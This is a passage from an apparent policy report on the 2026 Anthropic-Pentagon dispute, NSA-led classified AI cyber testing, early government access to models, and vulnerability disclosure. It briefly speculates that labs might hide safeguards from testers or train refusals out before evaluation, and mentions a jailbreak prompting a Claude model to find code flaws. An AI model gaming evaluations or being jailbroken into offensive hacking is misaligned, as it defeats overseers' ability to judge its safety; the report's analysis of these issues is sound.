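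Neither case had clearly ended by late 2026. The government appealed Lin's temporary order in April, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the Washington court ruled. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the other case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed decisions favoring the executive in three major cases since 2018.

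### Who should decide

The Pentagon's best argument is that defense policy should be accountable to voters. Voters choose the president, who appoints the defense secretary, and Congress and the courts set limits on both, but nobody elected Amodei. If a supplier can decide which lawful operations its product will support, part of the country's defense policy depends on the views of a company's management, which might change with the next chief executive. As Katsas put it, the president and the secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

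The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington case. Joel Thayer, a senior fellow there, said a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but can't expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Dependence does matter, because an army that has built its planning around one model can't replace it quickly, and a restriction that seemed harmless at the start may become a serious constraint in a war.

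But the democratic argument only supports buying from someone else. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help move the Pentagon to one of them. A company that refuses to sell a product for a certain use can't veto the operation if competitors will do the job. Thayer himself accepts that a company can walk away. The argument doesn't justify making a contractor end its unrelated business with Anthropic, or calling Anthropic a saboteur when it negotiated openly.

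The case for "any lawful use" also depends on the law forbidding what citizens would want it to forbid. Anthropic argued that the law doesn't yet do this for surveillance. A defender of the Pentagon can reply that Congress, not a contractor, should fill such gaps. That is right in principle, but it leaves people unprotected until Congress acts.

The opposing argument is that if a company faces losing billions for keeping two restrictions its customer had tolerated for two years, other labs will hesitate to adopt their own. Anthropic made this point when it asked for a rehearing, warning that the decision puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Employees of its competitors OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting it. So did a group of former service secretaries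 and retired senior officers. The Industry Trade Associations' *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) described canceled contracts and frozen partnerships, and Lin cited their members' fear that the same could happen to them.

Later events are consistent with this but don't prove it. Google reportedly agreed in April to adjust its filters at the government's request, and in May eight companies accepted "lawful operational use". But Google had dropped its bans on weapons and surveillance in February 2025, months before the dispute began, and Hegseth said the other vendors had never raised such concerns, so the companies might have signed anyway. OpenAI says it got the Pentagon to remove a demand for "minimal refusal rates" that same February, so labs could still refuse some demands.

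Anthropic's own behavior is better evidence of pressure. Before anyone had threatened it, the company agreed to give up most of its military restrictions to get onto GenAI.mil, in ordinary negotiations with a customer it wanted to keep. It made no further concessions in response to the public threats, the ultimatum and the designation. Outsiders would probably know much less about the negotiations without the lawsuit.

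### Memorandum 11

In June 2026, while both cases were pending, the White House made the Pentagon's position a general rule. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 requires that no vendor be able to disable or alter an AI system the military relies on. It also requires the government to end its contracts with firms that show a "pattern of conduct" against the policy.

The first part is reasonable on engineering grounds. No army should depend on a weapon or planning tool that a supplier can switch off remotely, and the rule would make sense even if the supplier had no usage policy. Oddly, it suits Anthropic's arrangement better than OpenAI's. Lin found that Anthropic couldn't alter a deployed model, while OpenAI says it can update its filters at any time during the contract. Whether a new filter counts as altering the system will depend on how officials apply the memorandum. Applying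 it strictly would remove the strongest protection that OpenAI described when it announced its deal.

The second part is harder for a lab to plan around. A single refusal is presumably not a pattern, but insisting on the same restriction in three negotiations might be. Public criticism might count too, given how Michael's memorandum used Anthropic's statements to the press. A cautious company would avoid anything that might count, and the easiest way to do that is not to propose restrictions.

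The memorandum allows waivers, including for "test and evaluation arrangements", so the government can stop buying a lab's models but keep testing them. This is sensible, because a model doesn't become less dangerous to the public when the Pentagon stops using it. If anything, officials need to know more about a powerful model when they no longer talk to its maker every week.

### Testing a lab the government has blacklisted

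The events of February and March 2026 show why such an exception is useful. Agencies that had nothing to do with the contract dispute followed Trump's order within days. The NNSA, the nuclear weapons agency that had built a classifier with Anthropic, told its teams to pause NNSA-funded work that used Anthropic's models and sent the company stop-work orders. Offices of the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, removed Anthropic's products from their systems. An agency could stop using Claude for office work and still test it for weapons knowledge, but a stop-work order written in a hurry could easily halt both.

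Anthropic evidently remained one of the government's most important subjects for testing while under a Pentagon ban. In April the company briefed senior officials on Mythos, a new model with strong cyber abilities, before releasing it externally, and according to news reports, the NSA deployed it soon afterwards. By September the White House wanted American officials to test Anthropic's new models before the British did.

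In Lin's account of the facts, no official asks an evaluator to make Claude look better or worse, and CAISI plays no part in the decision to designate Anthropic. Before the Pentagon used a new Claude model, the department and its cloud providers tested it on prompts that imitated real work and compared its answers with those of people and earlier baselines. Anthropic neither ran nor supervised these evaluations. If they had revealed hidden biases or unpredictable behavior, Michael could have cited them. The government's records contain no discussion of why this testing would fail to catch the problems he described.

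A buyer that wanted to punish a lab did so without any test results, good or bad, so nobody needed to corrupt the evaluators. At the oral argument in May, Katsas worried that "the model is still unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Testing is meant to reduce that uncertainty, but it played little part in the case for the designation.

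The September ruling could still affect testing indirectly. The majority counted Claude's refusals of government requests as evidence that the model was a security risk, while a safety evaluator may count the same kind of refusal as a success. A lab that expects procurement officials to see its model's refusals has a reason to share less with government testers, or to train the refusals out before testing. Anthropic doesn't seem to have reacted this way, and a lab that hides its safeguards from testers loses their help in fixing flaws. A lab with more government business and less attachment to its restrictions would be more tempted.

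A waiver under Memorandum 11 would let the testing continue, but it would not keep the findings from the buyers, who belong to the same taskforce as CAISI. Testing a blacklisted lab's models would also depend on official permission, so if an administration refused or withdrew the waiver, evaluators could lose access to a model because of a dispute over how the Pentagon may use it.

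## Who runs the tests and who sees the results

Before President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, the government's main tester of AI models was CAISI, a civilian body that published some of its work. The order lets the director of the NSA decide which models are dangerously good at hacking. On 5 June, Trump signed Memorandum 11, which contains a waiver for testing. By 9 June, officials had told CAISI to stop publishing.

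The administration had argued for weeks about who should run the tests. In May the White House wanted to put an AI evaluation center inside the intelligence community, and Commerce Department officials resisted, according to a Washington Post report summarized in Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026). The order didn't create such a center, but it gave Commerce a much smaller role than the NSA.

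### What the order assigns

Section 3 of the order gave three departments 60 days to build a classified benchmark for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The departments were the Treasury, the Pentagon (acting through the NSA's director) and the Department of Homeland Security (acting through the director of CISA, its cyber defense agency). They had to consult several other officials, including the commerce secretary, acting through the director of NIST. The order doesn't mention CAISI, which is part of NIST.

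The departments also had to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The White House text then assigns "such a determination" to the NSA's director. On a strict reading, those words refer only to setting the threshold. Most readers think they also refer to decisions about individual models. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) and Hickok's *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026) both use this broader reading. The difference is small in practice, because an official who sets a secret threshold already has most of the control over which models are covered.

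Before deciding, the director consults the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and officials from the Pentagon, but does not need their agreement. NIST had a say in how to build the test, but its parent department, Commerce, is not among those consulted, so NIST has no guaranteed say in how the NSA applies it.

| Step | Who acts | Can a lab decline? |
|---|---|---|
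| Build the classified benchmark | Treasury, the NSA and CISA | No |
| Set the threshold and label models | The NSA's director, after consulting others | No |
| Ask whether a model in development is covered | The lab | Yes |
| Give the government early access | The lab | Yes |
| Choose trusted partners | The lab and the government together | Yes |

Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* points out that the agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", so a lab may never learn how its model scored. Hickok, who heads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, adds that classification may keep the result from developers without a security clearance. This could make the test less useful for safety, because a lab that knew only that the NSA had labeled its model would have to guess what to fix.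 For example, if a lab knew that its model had crossed the threshold because it was unusually good at breaking into the control systems of power stations, it could train the model to refuse such requests or build a filter for them.

The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. A model that could guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, but was mediocre at hacking, would not be a covered frontier model. Josh Gottheimer, the senior Democrat on the House subcommittee that oversees the NSA, called the order a step in the right direction. But in his office's *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026), he also complained that a purely voluntary order "lacks real teeth" and said labs must share models that could help create new bioweapons. CAISI's remit still includes biological and chemical weapons, so the government can test for them, but an alarming result doesn't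 trigger anything under the order.

### How voluntary the program is

Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new AI models. Officials therefore can't use this section to require a license, but they could still require one if another law allows it.

That distinction mattered ten days later, on 12 June, when the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply with a directive about its new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended access to both worldwide. The bureau had never used its export powers this way before, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), which the nonprofit filed in a lawsuit over the secrecy of the testing program. The bureau lifted the controls on 30 June. The testing program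 remained voluntary throughout, but any lab deciding whether to take part had just seen that the government could restrict its models without its consent. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that Congress consider how the episode affects companies' compliance with the order.

In the Protect Democracy article *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) argues that the executive branch now chooses which companies can release their products. This is an overstatement because labs can refuse to take part in the program, though the June suspension makes the suspicion understandable.

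"You can decline the program. You can't decline the label," wrote Christopher Koopman, the chief executive of the Abundance Institute. He is right about the text, but the NSA needs a lab's cooperation to run benchmarks on a model before release. After release it can use the model like any other customer, but by then it is too late for a label to secure early access. An unwanted label would therefore matter mainly if officials used it to justify something else, such as another export directive.

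The Congressional Research Service says the program could miss dangerous models if a major developer declines to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the problem.

### CAISI stops publishing

The Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June, citing unnamed sources, that officials including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the Journal's report. CAISI would continue to evaluate models internally and work with other agencies. Some officials believed the order gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, told the Journal that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda but did not explain the pause.

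The instruction to pause applied to all of CAISI's public reports on models, and nobody announced when it would end. A short pause would have been easy to defend, because CAISI also tests models for hacking ability, and an agency designing a secret test has reason to check that its colleagues aren't publishing similar questions.

On 26 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Budd (2026) praised the NSA's expertise and wanted it to work with CAISI, but asked the two officials to let CAISI publish its findings "to the extent possible". He argued that publication helps other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models help American businesses avoid them. An administration that wants to beat China in AI might find this more persuasive than an appeal to transparency.

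CAISI had not resumed publication by 8 November, when ABC News carried the Associated Press's report on the center. Members of Congress had been asking why since August, and the White House did not answer the reporters' specific questions. In July, NIST started a program called AI Technology Evaluation, which will provide exclusive data for grading models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). The program may produce useful public scores, but it doesn't bring back CAISI's reports.

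The decision to resume now lies largely with the officials who received Budd's letter. In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites The Information. About six months earlier, before Trump signed the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the center. A White House official attributed the move to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department.

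### An evaluation anyone could check

Five weeks before the halt became public, CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model released in April 2026. CAISI (2026) estimated that the model was about eight months behind the frontier. According to Digital Today (2026), the evaluators used nine benchmarks in five areas and found that the model performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5. It scored about 200 points higher than Kimi K2.5, another Chinese model.

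Readers can check the main result against the models' release dates. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, eight months later. The comparison includes only models that the public can use. If an American lab was withholding a stronger model in April, as labs often do, the true gap was larger.

A reader could also object to the averaging. If the model were four months behind in mathematics and twelve in hacking, the average would still be eight, but someone worried about cyberattacks would care about the twelve-month gap. Because CAISI reported the areas and benchmarks, critics could weight them differently and argue for another figure.

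Researchers who doubted CAISI's scores could go further and run public benchmarks on DeepSeek V4 Pro themselves, because it is an open-weight model. Anyone can download the numbers that determine how it behaves and run it on their own computers.

This was a report on a foreign competitor's product that was already on the market. The public has seen less about American models, though in late 2024 the institute, under its old name, published joint reports with its British counterpart on their pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. It was not obliged to publish them, since the original agreements with the two labs didn't provide for public transparency, as the Congressional Research Service notes. The halt therefore ended both the reports on Chinese models and the prospect of more reports like those from 2024. Hickok described CAISI's work as "censored",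 a fair word for an instruction to stop public reports, even though CAISI already gave many of its findings on American models only to the labs.

Federal buyers may be better informed than the public. CAISI signed a memorandum with GSA to support evaluations during procurement, according to NIST. The halt to public reports doesn't appear to affect this work. A federal official choosing between two models may be able to get CAISI's help, while a hospital making the same choice can't read its reports.

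### The unpublished framework

The order also required a voluntary framework for how labs and the government would deal with each other. Officials finished it by the 1 August deadline. According to The Next Web's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, a White House official would not say how the government would disclose results, which metrics would apply or when the program would start, because officials were still working out these details with the companies. The companies were therefore helping to decide who would see the results of tests on their own products.

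Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from Axios, whose reporters spoke to people briefed on the White House's meetings. Protect Democracy summarized Axios's reporting in its court filing. The framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source system whose advanced capabilities could put national security at risk, but it does not clearly define "advanced capabilities" or the level of risk. Several parts of the administration carry out the review.

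On 4 August the White House told developers that open-weight models would be outside the program. At a cybersecurity conference in Las Vegas that day, Cairncross said he wanted the whole world to adopt American open-source AI, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). He was on stage with the chief executive of Reflection, the startup that had joined the Pentagon's agreements for classified networks in May.

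Testing before release matters more for open-weight models than for closed ones. If someone finds a danger after release, a lab can withdraw a closed model or add filters, but it can't recall an open one that thousands of people have downloaded. The exclusion still has some justification, because outsiders can examine open models after release and so depend less on the government's tests, and Chinese developers would be unlikely to volunteer for a review by the NSA. The administration may also have worried that a review would slow American developers down, although a delay of up to 30 days is short when a release can't be undone.

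The White House chose not to publish the framework. One official told Axios that things being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The framework was still unpublished when CBS News looked into it on 10 September.

Protect Democracy had asked for it on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records, and sued on 1 September. The government quickly released 132 pages with nearly everything blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, learned little from them except that Kratsios and Ethan Klein, the government's chief technology officer, had taken part in the conversation. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to four kinds of record, including the framework's text and its legal basis.

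On 30 October Cairncross's office refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. This was despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The office did have to list what it was withholding, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the list:

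- A seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July.
- A seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security from 24 May. The government offered this as the record that covers the program's legal authority.
- Another 28 records, nearly all emails to AI labs, which identify the trusted partners cleared to receive a covered model before release. They run from 25 June to 17 September.

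The dates of the emails suggest that officials were already clearing partners five weeks before they finished the rules. The emails also show that labs at least sometimes learn that the government is treating a model as covered, though the order leaves questions about their scores open.

The government cited several legal grounds for withholding the framework, including an exemption for national security information. The office wrote that disclosure could cause "grave damage". That exemption applies only to classified information, but an official had implied in August that the document was unclassified. It may have contained classified passages all along, or someone may have classified it later. Protect Democracy argues that under the order only the benchmark was supposed to be classified, and that the government had already shared the framework with private companies. The text of the order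 supports the first claim. The second doesn't prove that the framework was unclassified, because companies can hold classified information if their staff have clearances. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the question by 6 November.

### What secrecy costs

When test questions are secret, the most obvious loss is replication, because nobody outside government can repeat the test. Scientists gain confidence in a result when someone else repeats the test and gets the same answer. Researchers can run their own hacking tests on a closed model once a lab releases it, but usually only with its safeguards in place. If their result differs from the government's, they can't tell whether the cause is a different model, different questions or a mistake.

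The public also loses a way to compare labs. Each lab publishes tests of its own models and chooses which tests to run and how, so the same score may mean different things at OpenAI and Anthropic. A benchmark that the government runs the same way on every model would solve this. The NSA will presumably have a ranking from such a benchmark, but the companies that have to defend themselves against these models won't be able to use it.

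Mistakes in the tests are also more likely to go uncorrected. Suppose the benchmark has 100 machines for a model to break into and the threshold is 65, but ten of the machines are faulty and impossible to break into. A model that breaks into 63 of the other 90 avoids the label, although its success rate on the working machines is 70%. Outside researchers who reran the tests would probably notice that no model ever got into those ten machines. The NSA's staff might notice too, but nobody else could tell whether they had.

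The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, similarly criticizes how the order divides the work. The NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider with the right expertise can catch an error. The group wants outside assessors and published criteria for trusted partners. Defenders of the order can point out that the director must consult other officials, some of whom know a great deal about cybersecurity. Those officials are a check on obvious blunders, but they work for the same administration and may share its reasons for wanting a particular answer.

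Courts need evidence that both sides can challenge. In the Anthropic cases, judges had to decide how much to worry about Claude's unpredictability, and test results played little part. Secret results won't help much in the next similar dispute, because although a judge can read classified documents in private, a company can't easily rebut a test that its lawyers haven't seen. Order 14409 also wouldn't help a lab contest its label, since it states that it creates no rights anyone can enforce against the government.

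Hickok's main complaint concerns Congress and the press. She points out that the order doesn't require unclassified summaries for Congress or give a role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The intelligence committees oversee the NSA and can ask for secret briefings, but most of the members who would vote on an AI law don't sit on those committees, and those who do can't use what they learn in a public debate. State lawmakers have even less information. Protect Democracy told the court that California's legislature was about to vote on AI standards without having seen the federal framework.

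She also wrote that outsiders would be unable to get the benchmark's criteria or results through freedom of information requests. The order doesn't change the law on such requests, but Protect Democracy's experience supports her prediction. The group asked only for the rules and the names of participants, which are much less sensitive than the test questions, and got almost nothing.

### The case for keeping results secret

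Hickok acknowledges the best reason for a classified benchmark, which is that a public one would help adversaries work out which exploits the government can and can't detect. If the test covered web servers and office networks but left out satellite links, a foreign intelligence service that read it would learn where American officials weren't looking. The usual comparison with other kinds of safety testing is therefore only partly apt. The government publishes the results of its car crash tests, as the Associated Press's report on CAISI notes, but nobody can use those results to cause crashes.

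The argument for secrecy is strong for the test questions but weaker for almost everything else. Keeping the threshold secret may stop a lab from training a model to score just below it, but the agencies can already share assessments with developers if they choose. Attackers can use a score to judge which model is worth stealing, but labs publish many scores themselves, and attackers can try a model once it is on sale. The case for secrecy is better in the weeks before release, when defenders are still fixing the flaws that a model has found.

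The argument is hardest to apply to the framework. A document about who reviews a model and for how long need not contain any exploits. It might describe how the government stores an unreleased model, which could help a thief, but officials could black out those passages and publish the rest. The framework is seven pages long and describes a voluntary program, but the government says it can't separate anything releasable from the secret material.

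At the Las Vegas conference, Cairncross also defended the administration's informal approach by saying that AI moves so fast that a regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours. He wanted a flexible structure in which the government and companies exchange information. Detailed rules may age badly, as he suggests, but the government could revise them often and publish each revision. The Next Web reports a more modest defense from the program's supporters, who think a voluntary scheme now is better than a mandatory one that arrives years late. They have a point about timing, but the government could publish the rules of a voluntary scheme just as quickly.

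Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, made the bluntest argument for the NSA's involvement when he said in May that the agency needed access to the most capable hacking tools and that "it would be insane not to do that". The NSA defends government networks, so it clearly should know what the newest models can do to them. But Himes also wanted the Commerce Department to have a role, and CAISI could publish reports even if the NSA had early access. His argument also supports letting the NSA use the models as well as test them, since he was talking about "hacking tools" for the agency that does much of America's hacking.

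## Early government access to new capabilities

The NSA agrees with Himes that it should have the best tools. On 27 August 2026 its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said at a conference in Bethesda, Maryland, that the agency wanted "access to all the models" and was "going to take advantage of that". He named no companies and did not say whether any lab had given the agency an unreleased model. Defense One pointed out that "access" may mean several things, including use through a company's own service, a copy inside a government network, and security tests of classified systems.

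### What "access" can mean

An agency may test a model and report on how dangerous it is. It may run the model on its own systems to help staff write code, summarize reports or look for weak points in the agency's networks. It may also use the model in operations, for example to break into a foreign ministry's email. These operations affect people outside the government, who may never learn of them.

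CAISI is a civilian tester and doesn't spy on anyone, so if someone there asks a model to break into a mail server, the request is almost certainly a test. Someone at the NSA who makes the same request may be testing the model, checking the security of a server the Pentagon uses, or preparing to break into a server in Tehran. The lab can't tell which from the request, and on a classified network most of its staff can't read the request at all.

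A test can also become preparation for an attack without anyone deciding it should. The best way to learn whether a model can break into a well-defended network is to try it on a realistic one. If the model succeeds against an accurate copy of a Chinese military network, the agency has both a test result and a plan for attacking the real network.

In June, Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the NSA's director had told him that Anthropic's Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks, but in hours". A US official later told The Economist's defense editor that Warner had misunderstood and that the NSA's own red team had been testing internal networks, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026).

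The administration has asked the NSA to test models and to use them. Under Executive Order 14409, the agency's director decides which models count as covered frontier models. A national security directive issued the same month ordered defense and intelligence agencies to give their staff the most advanced models without delay.

### The 30 days

Under the order, a lab may give the government access to a covered frontier model up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The limit doesn't cover the time between that release and the public one, so the public may wait longer. If partners get a model 30 days after the government does, and the public gets it two weeks after that, the government will have had it for 44 days before the public. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, but Trump rejected it because he feared it would stifle innovation, according to the Brennan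 Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

The White House order attaches conditions to this access. Confidentiality and nondisclosure rules would stop officials from passing on what they learn. Cybersecurity and insider-risk rules would protect the model from hackers and dishonest employees, and intellectual property rules would protect the lab's designs from competitors. These rules mainly serve the lab. The order also calls for "use" requirements, which are the only conditions that could keep the NSA's hackers from using a test model in their operations.

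The order doesn't specify those requirements, which might allow only evaluation or might allow any lawful purpose. The framework presumably settles this, but it is unpublished, so the public can't tell whether the government may use a covered model in operations during the 30 days. The law firm Ropes & Gray advised developers to examine the terms before opting in, mainly because of the risk to their intellectual property and competitive position. People whose data an agency might search have at least as much interest in the terms, but they won't get to see a draft.

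It's also unclear what happens if the 30 days run out while officials are still testing the model or arguing with the lab about a fix. The Brennan Center thinks the lab could apparently release the model anyway, since the program is voluntary, but would know that it might face legal and financial retaliation.

The lab and the government choose the trusted partners together. Under the order, early access is meant to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, but there are no criteria for choosing the partners. Another section directs CISA to help operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. A small hospital may have nobody who could use such a model, so a lab that wants quick results will probably prefer a large bank or a cloud company.

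### What the NSA did with Mythos

The best documented case of early access began before the order. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to about 40 organizations under a program called Project Glasswing. Anthropic named 12 of them. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the NSA was one of the others, although its parent department, the Pentagon, was calling Anthropic a supply chain risk in court. Two days later, another Axios *Scoop* (2026) reported that CISA, the civilian cyber defense agency, did not have the model.

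The NSA first used Mythos on its own systems. It then used Mythos to look for flaws in Microsoft's software and was reportedly impressed by the model's speed, according to eWeek's *NSA Tests Anthropic's Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws*. By June the Financial Times was reporting that the agency had become interested in using the model offensively.

News sites that summarized the Financial Times story differed on how far the NSA had gone in using Mythos for offensive cyber operations. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*, the agency was already using the model in such operations, and about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were on site to adapt it and support its use. According to TechRepublic's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*, the agency had begun to explore such use. It isn't clear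 whether the engineers had any part in live operations.

In August the New York Times published a report that The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted as *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026). Officials said the NSA was using versions of Mythos on an "experimental" basis to test the defenses of American military networks and to look for weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. A senior official who had recently left the government said giving up Mythos would have been "unilateral disarmament". At the time, the Pentagon was not letting Claude do intelligence analysis or write code.

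The foreign work, described as "experimental," was partly an evaluation, since officials wanted to gauge whether Mythos could get into highly protected networks. But any vulnerability it found in a real Chinese network would also give the agency a way in.

The NSA's red teams got Mythos through Glasswing, before the 30-day program existed, so none of this shows that the agency misused a copy it had received for safety testing. Anthropic also almost certainly knew about the agency's interests if its own engineers were working there. Hacking foreign networks didn't violate the two restrictions that Anthropic had fought to keep, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. The case does show that an agency with several missions can move from checking its own networks to examining other people's in about two months.

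The NSA's British counterparts said they had access to Mythos, which the public couldn't use, through UK AISI. They may have used it only to defend British networks, but this arrangement comes closer to what critics fear because intelligence officials got the model through a testing body.

### A flaw found on the tenth day

The hardest decisions about early access may concern what a model finds. For example, on the tenth of the 30 days, an NSA evaluator might ask a covered model to examine a program that lets employees log in to their office network from home, used by thousands of companies, the Pentagon and several foreign governments. The model might find a previously unknown flaw that lets anyone in without a password. Security specialists call such a flaw a zero-day because the vendor has had no days to fix it.

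If the government tells the vendor about a software flaw, the vendor can write a patch that protects everyone who installs it, including America's rivals. Keeping the flaw secret lets the NSA use it to enter foreign networks, but leaves American hospitals and banks exposed to any criminal who discovers it.

The government has a procedure for this choice, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which "equities" means the competing interests of different agencies. The White House published the charter, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government*, in November 2017. Inside Privacy's *White House Releases Vulnerability Equities Policy and Processes* recounts that this followed allegations that major cyberattacks had exploited flaws the government had kept to itself. The charter gives priority to the public's interest in cybersecurity and to protecting infrastructure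 and the economy through disclosure.

The procedure applies to newly discovered flaws that are not publicly known. The agency that found the flaw submits a description to a secretariat. An Equities Review Board of representatives from the NSA, the CIA, the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security, the Commerce Department and others then considers the case. If the board favors disclosure, the government notifies the vendor within seven business days when possible, according to EPIC's *White House Vulnerability Review Charter Provides Process for Disclosing Tech Flaws* (2017). Otherwise the flaw can stay classified, and intelligence or law enforcement agencies may use it.

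The NSA runs the secretariat, which prepares the board's agendas, manages the flow of information and keeps the records, according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017). In the example, the agency that found the flaw and would most like to use it also organizes the meeting about whether to disclose it. The other departments can still outvote the NSA, and the charter requires a public report every year. However, a critic quoted in FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017) said that the process is "policy not law", so any administration can change it "with the stroke of a pen".

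A civilian evaluator such as CAISI would have no reason to argue for keeping the same discovery secret. It has no use for a way into a foreign ministry, and its reputation depends on finding flaws that someone then fixes, as OpenAI fixed the ones CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent. The charter covers government agencies in general, so CAISI might still have to submit a flaw in someone else's software to the board.

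The NSA has good reason to want a patch, because it protects military networks and some of them use the faulty program. But even in an agency whose staff care about defense, it is harder to get credit for disclosing the flaw than for exploiting it, because the director can brief the president on a stolen document but nobody hears about the attacks a patch prevents.

If the evaluator ran the model on the lab's own service, the lab might see the flaw and warn the vendor itself. An agency that wanted to decide for itself whether to disclose the flaw would ask for a copy on a classified network, a request it could also justify on ordinary security grounds.

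Early access also means that the flaw won't stay secret for long. Once 20 partners have the model, some of them will probably use it to search the same program. If each of the 20 has a one in ten chance of finding the flaw in the first month, and the chances are independent, the probability that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The secret is therefore most useful in the first few weeks, which encourages the agency to use it quickly. This also weakens the case for keeping the flaw secret, because doing so would leave American companies exposed for an advantage that will soon disappear.

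Even a decision to disclose might come late. If the board takes ten days to decide and the notice takes another seven business days, the vendor would get it around day 30, just as the partners receive the model.

The number of flaws is a larger problem. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* reports that Glasswing's partner companies found more than ten thousand in their own software, including hundreds of serious ones, but notes that Anthropic did not release the underlying data. At ten minutes per flaw, a board would need about 42 working weeks to review ten thousand. Rapid7, a security company, has called for updating the process as part of a wider plan for flaws that AI finds.

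The June order created a second channel by directing the Treasury, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, to form a clearinghouse with companies. The clearinghouse would coordinate the search for flaws, confirm them and distribute patches. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on the disclosure of security flaws, pointed out in its June issue that the clearinghouse could either complement the usual practice of reporting flaws to vendors or quietly compete with it. The order does not settle whether a flaw that the NSA finds during its 30 days goes to the clearinghouse or to the review board.

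### Deciding who else may use a model

Early access gives the government a lead, which it can extend by keeping a model from others. It did so three times in the spring and summer of 2026, in different ways.

The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to offer Mythos Preview to about 70 more companies. Officials thought Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. If capacity was short, adding customers could slow the service for the NSA, which was already using it. Lawfare noted that the White House made no such objection to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was widely available and, according to UK AISI, possibly better than Mythos at cyber tasks. Anthropic later expanded Glasswing to roughly 150 organizations.

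The export directive of 12 June went much further. It barred every foreign national, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic, from Mythos 5 and from Claude Fable 5, the version for the general public. Anthropic explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it could comply quickly only by turning both models off for everyone.

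The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. The company reviewed a demonstration and found that it had exposed only a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but the government did not publish evidence contradicting its account.

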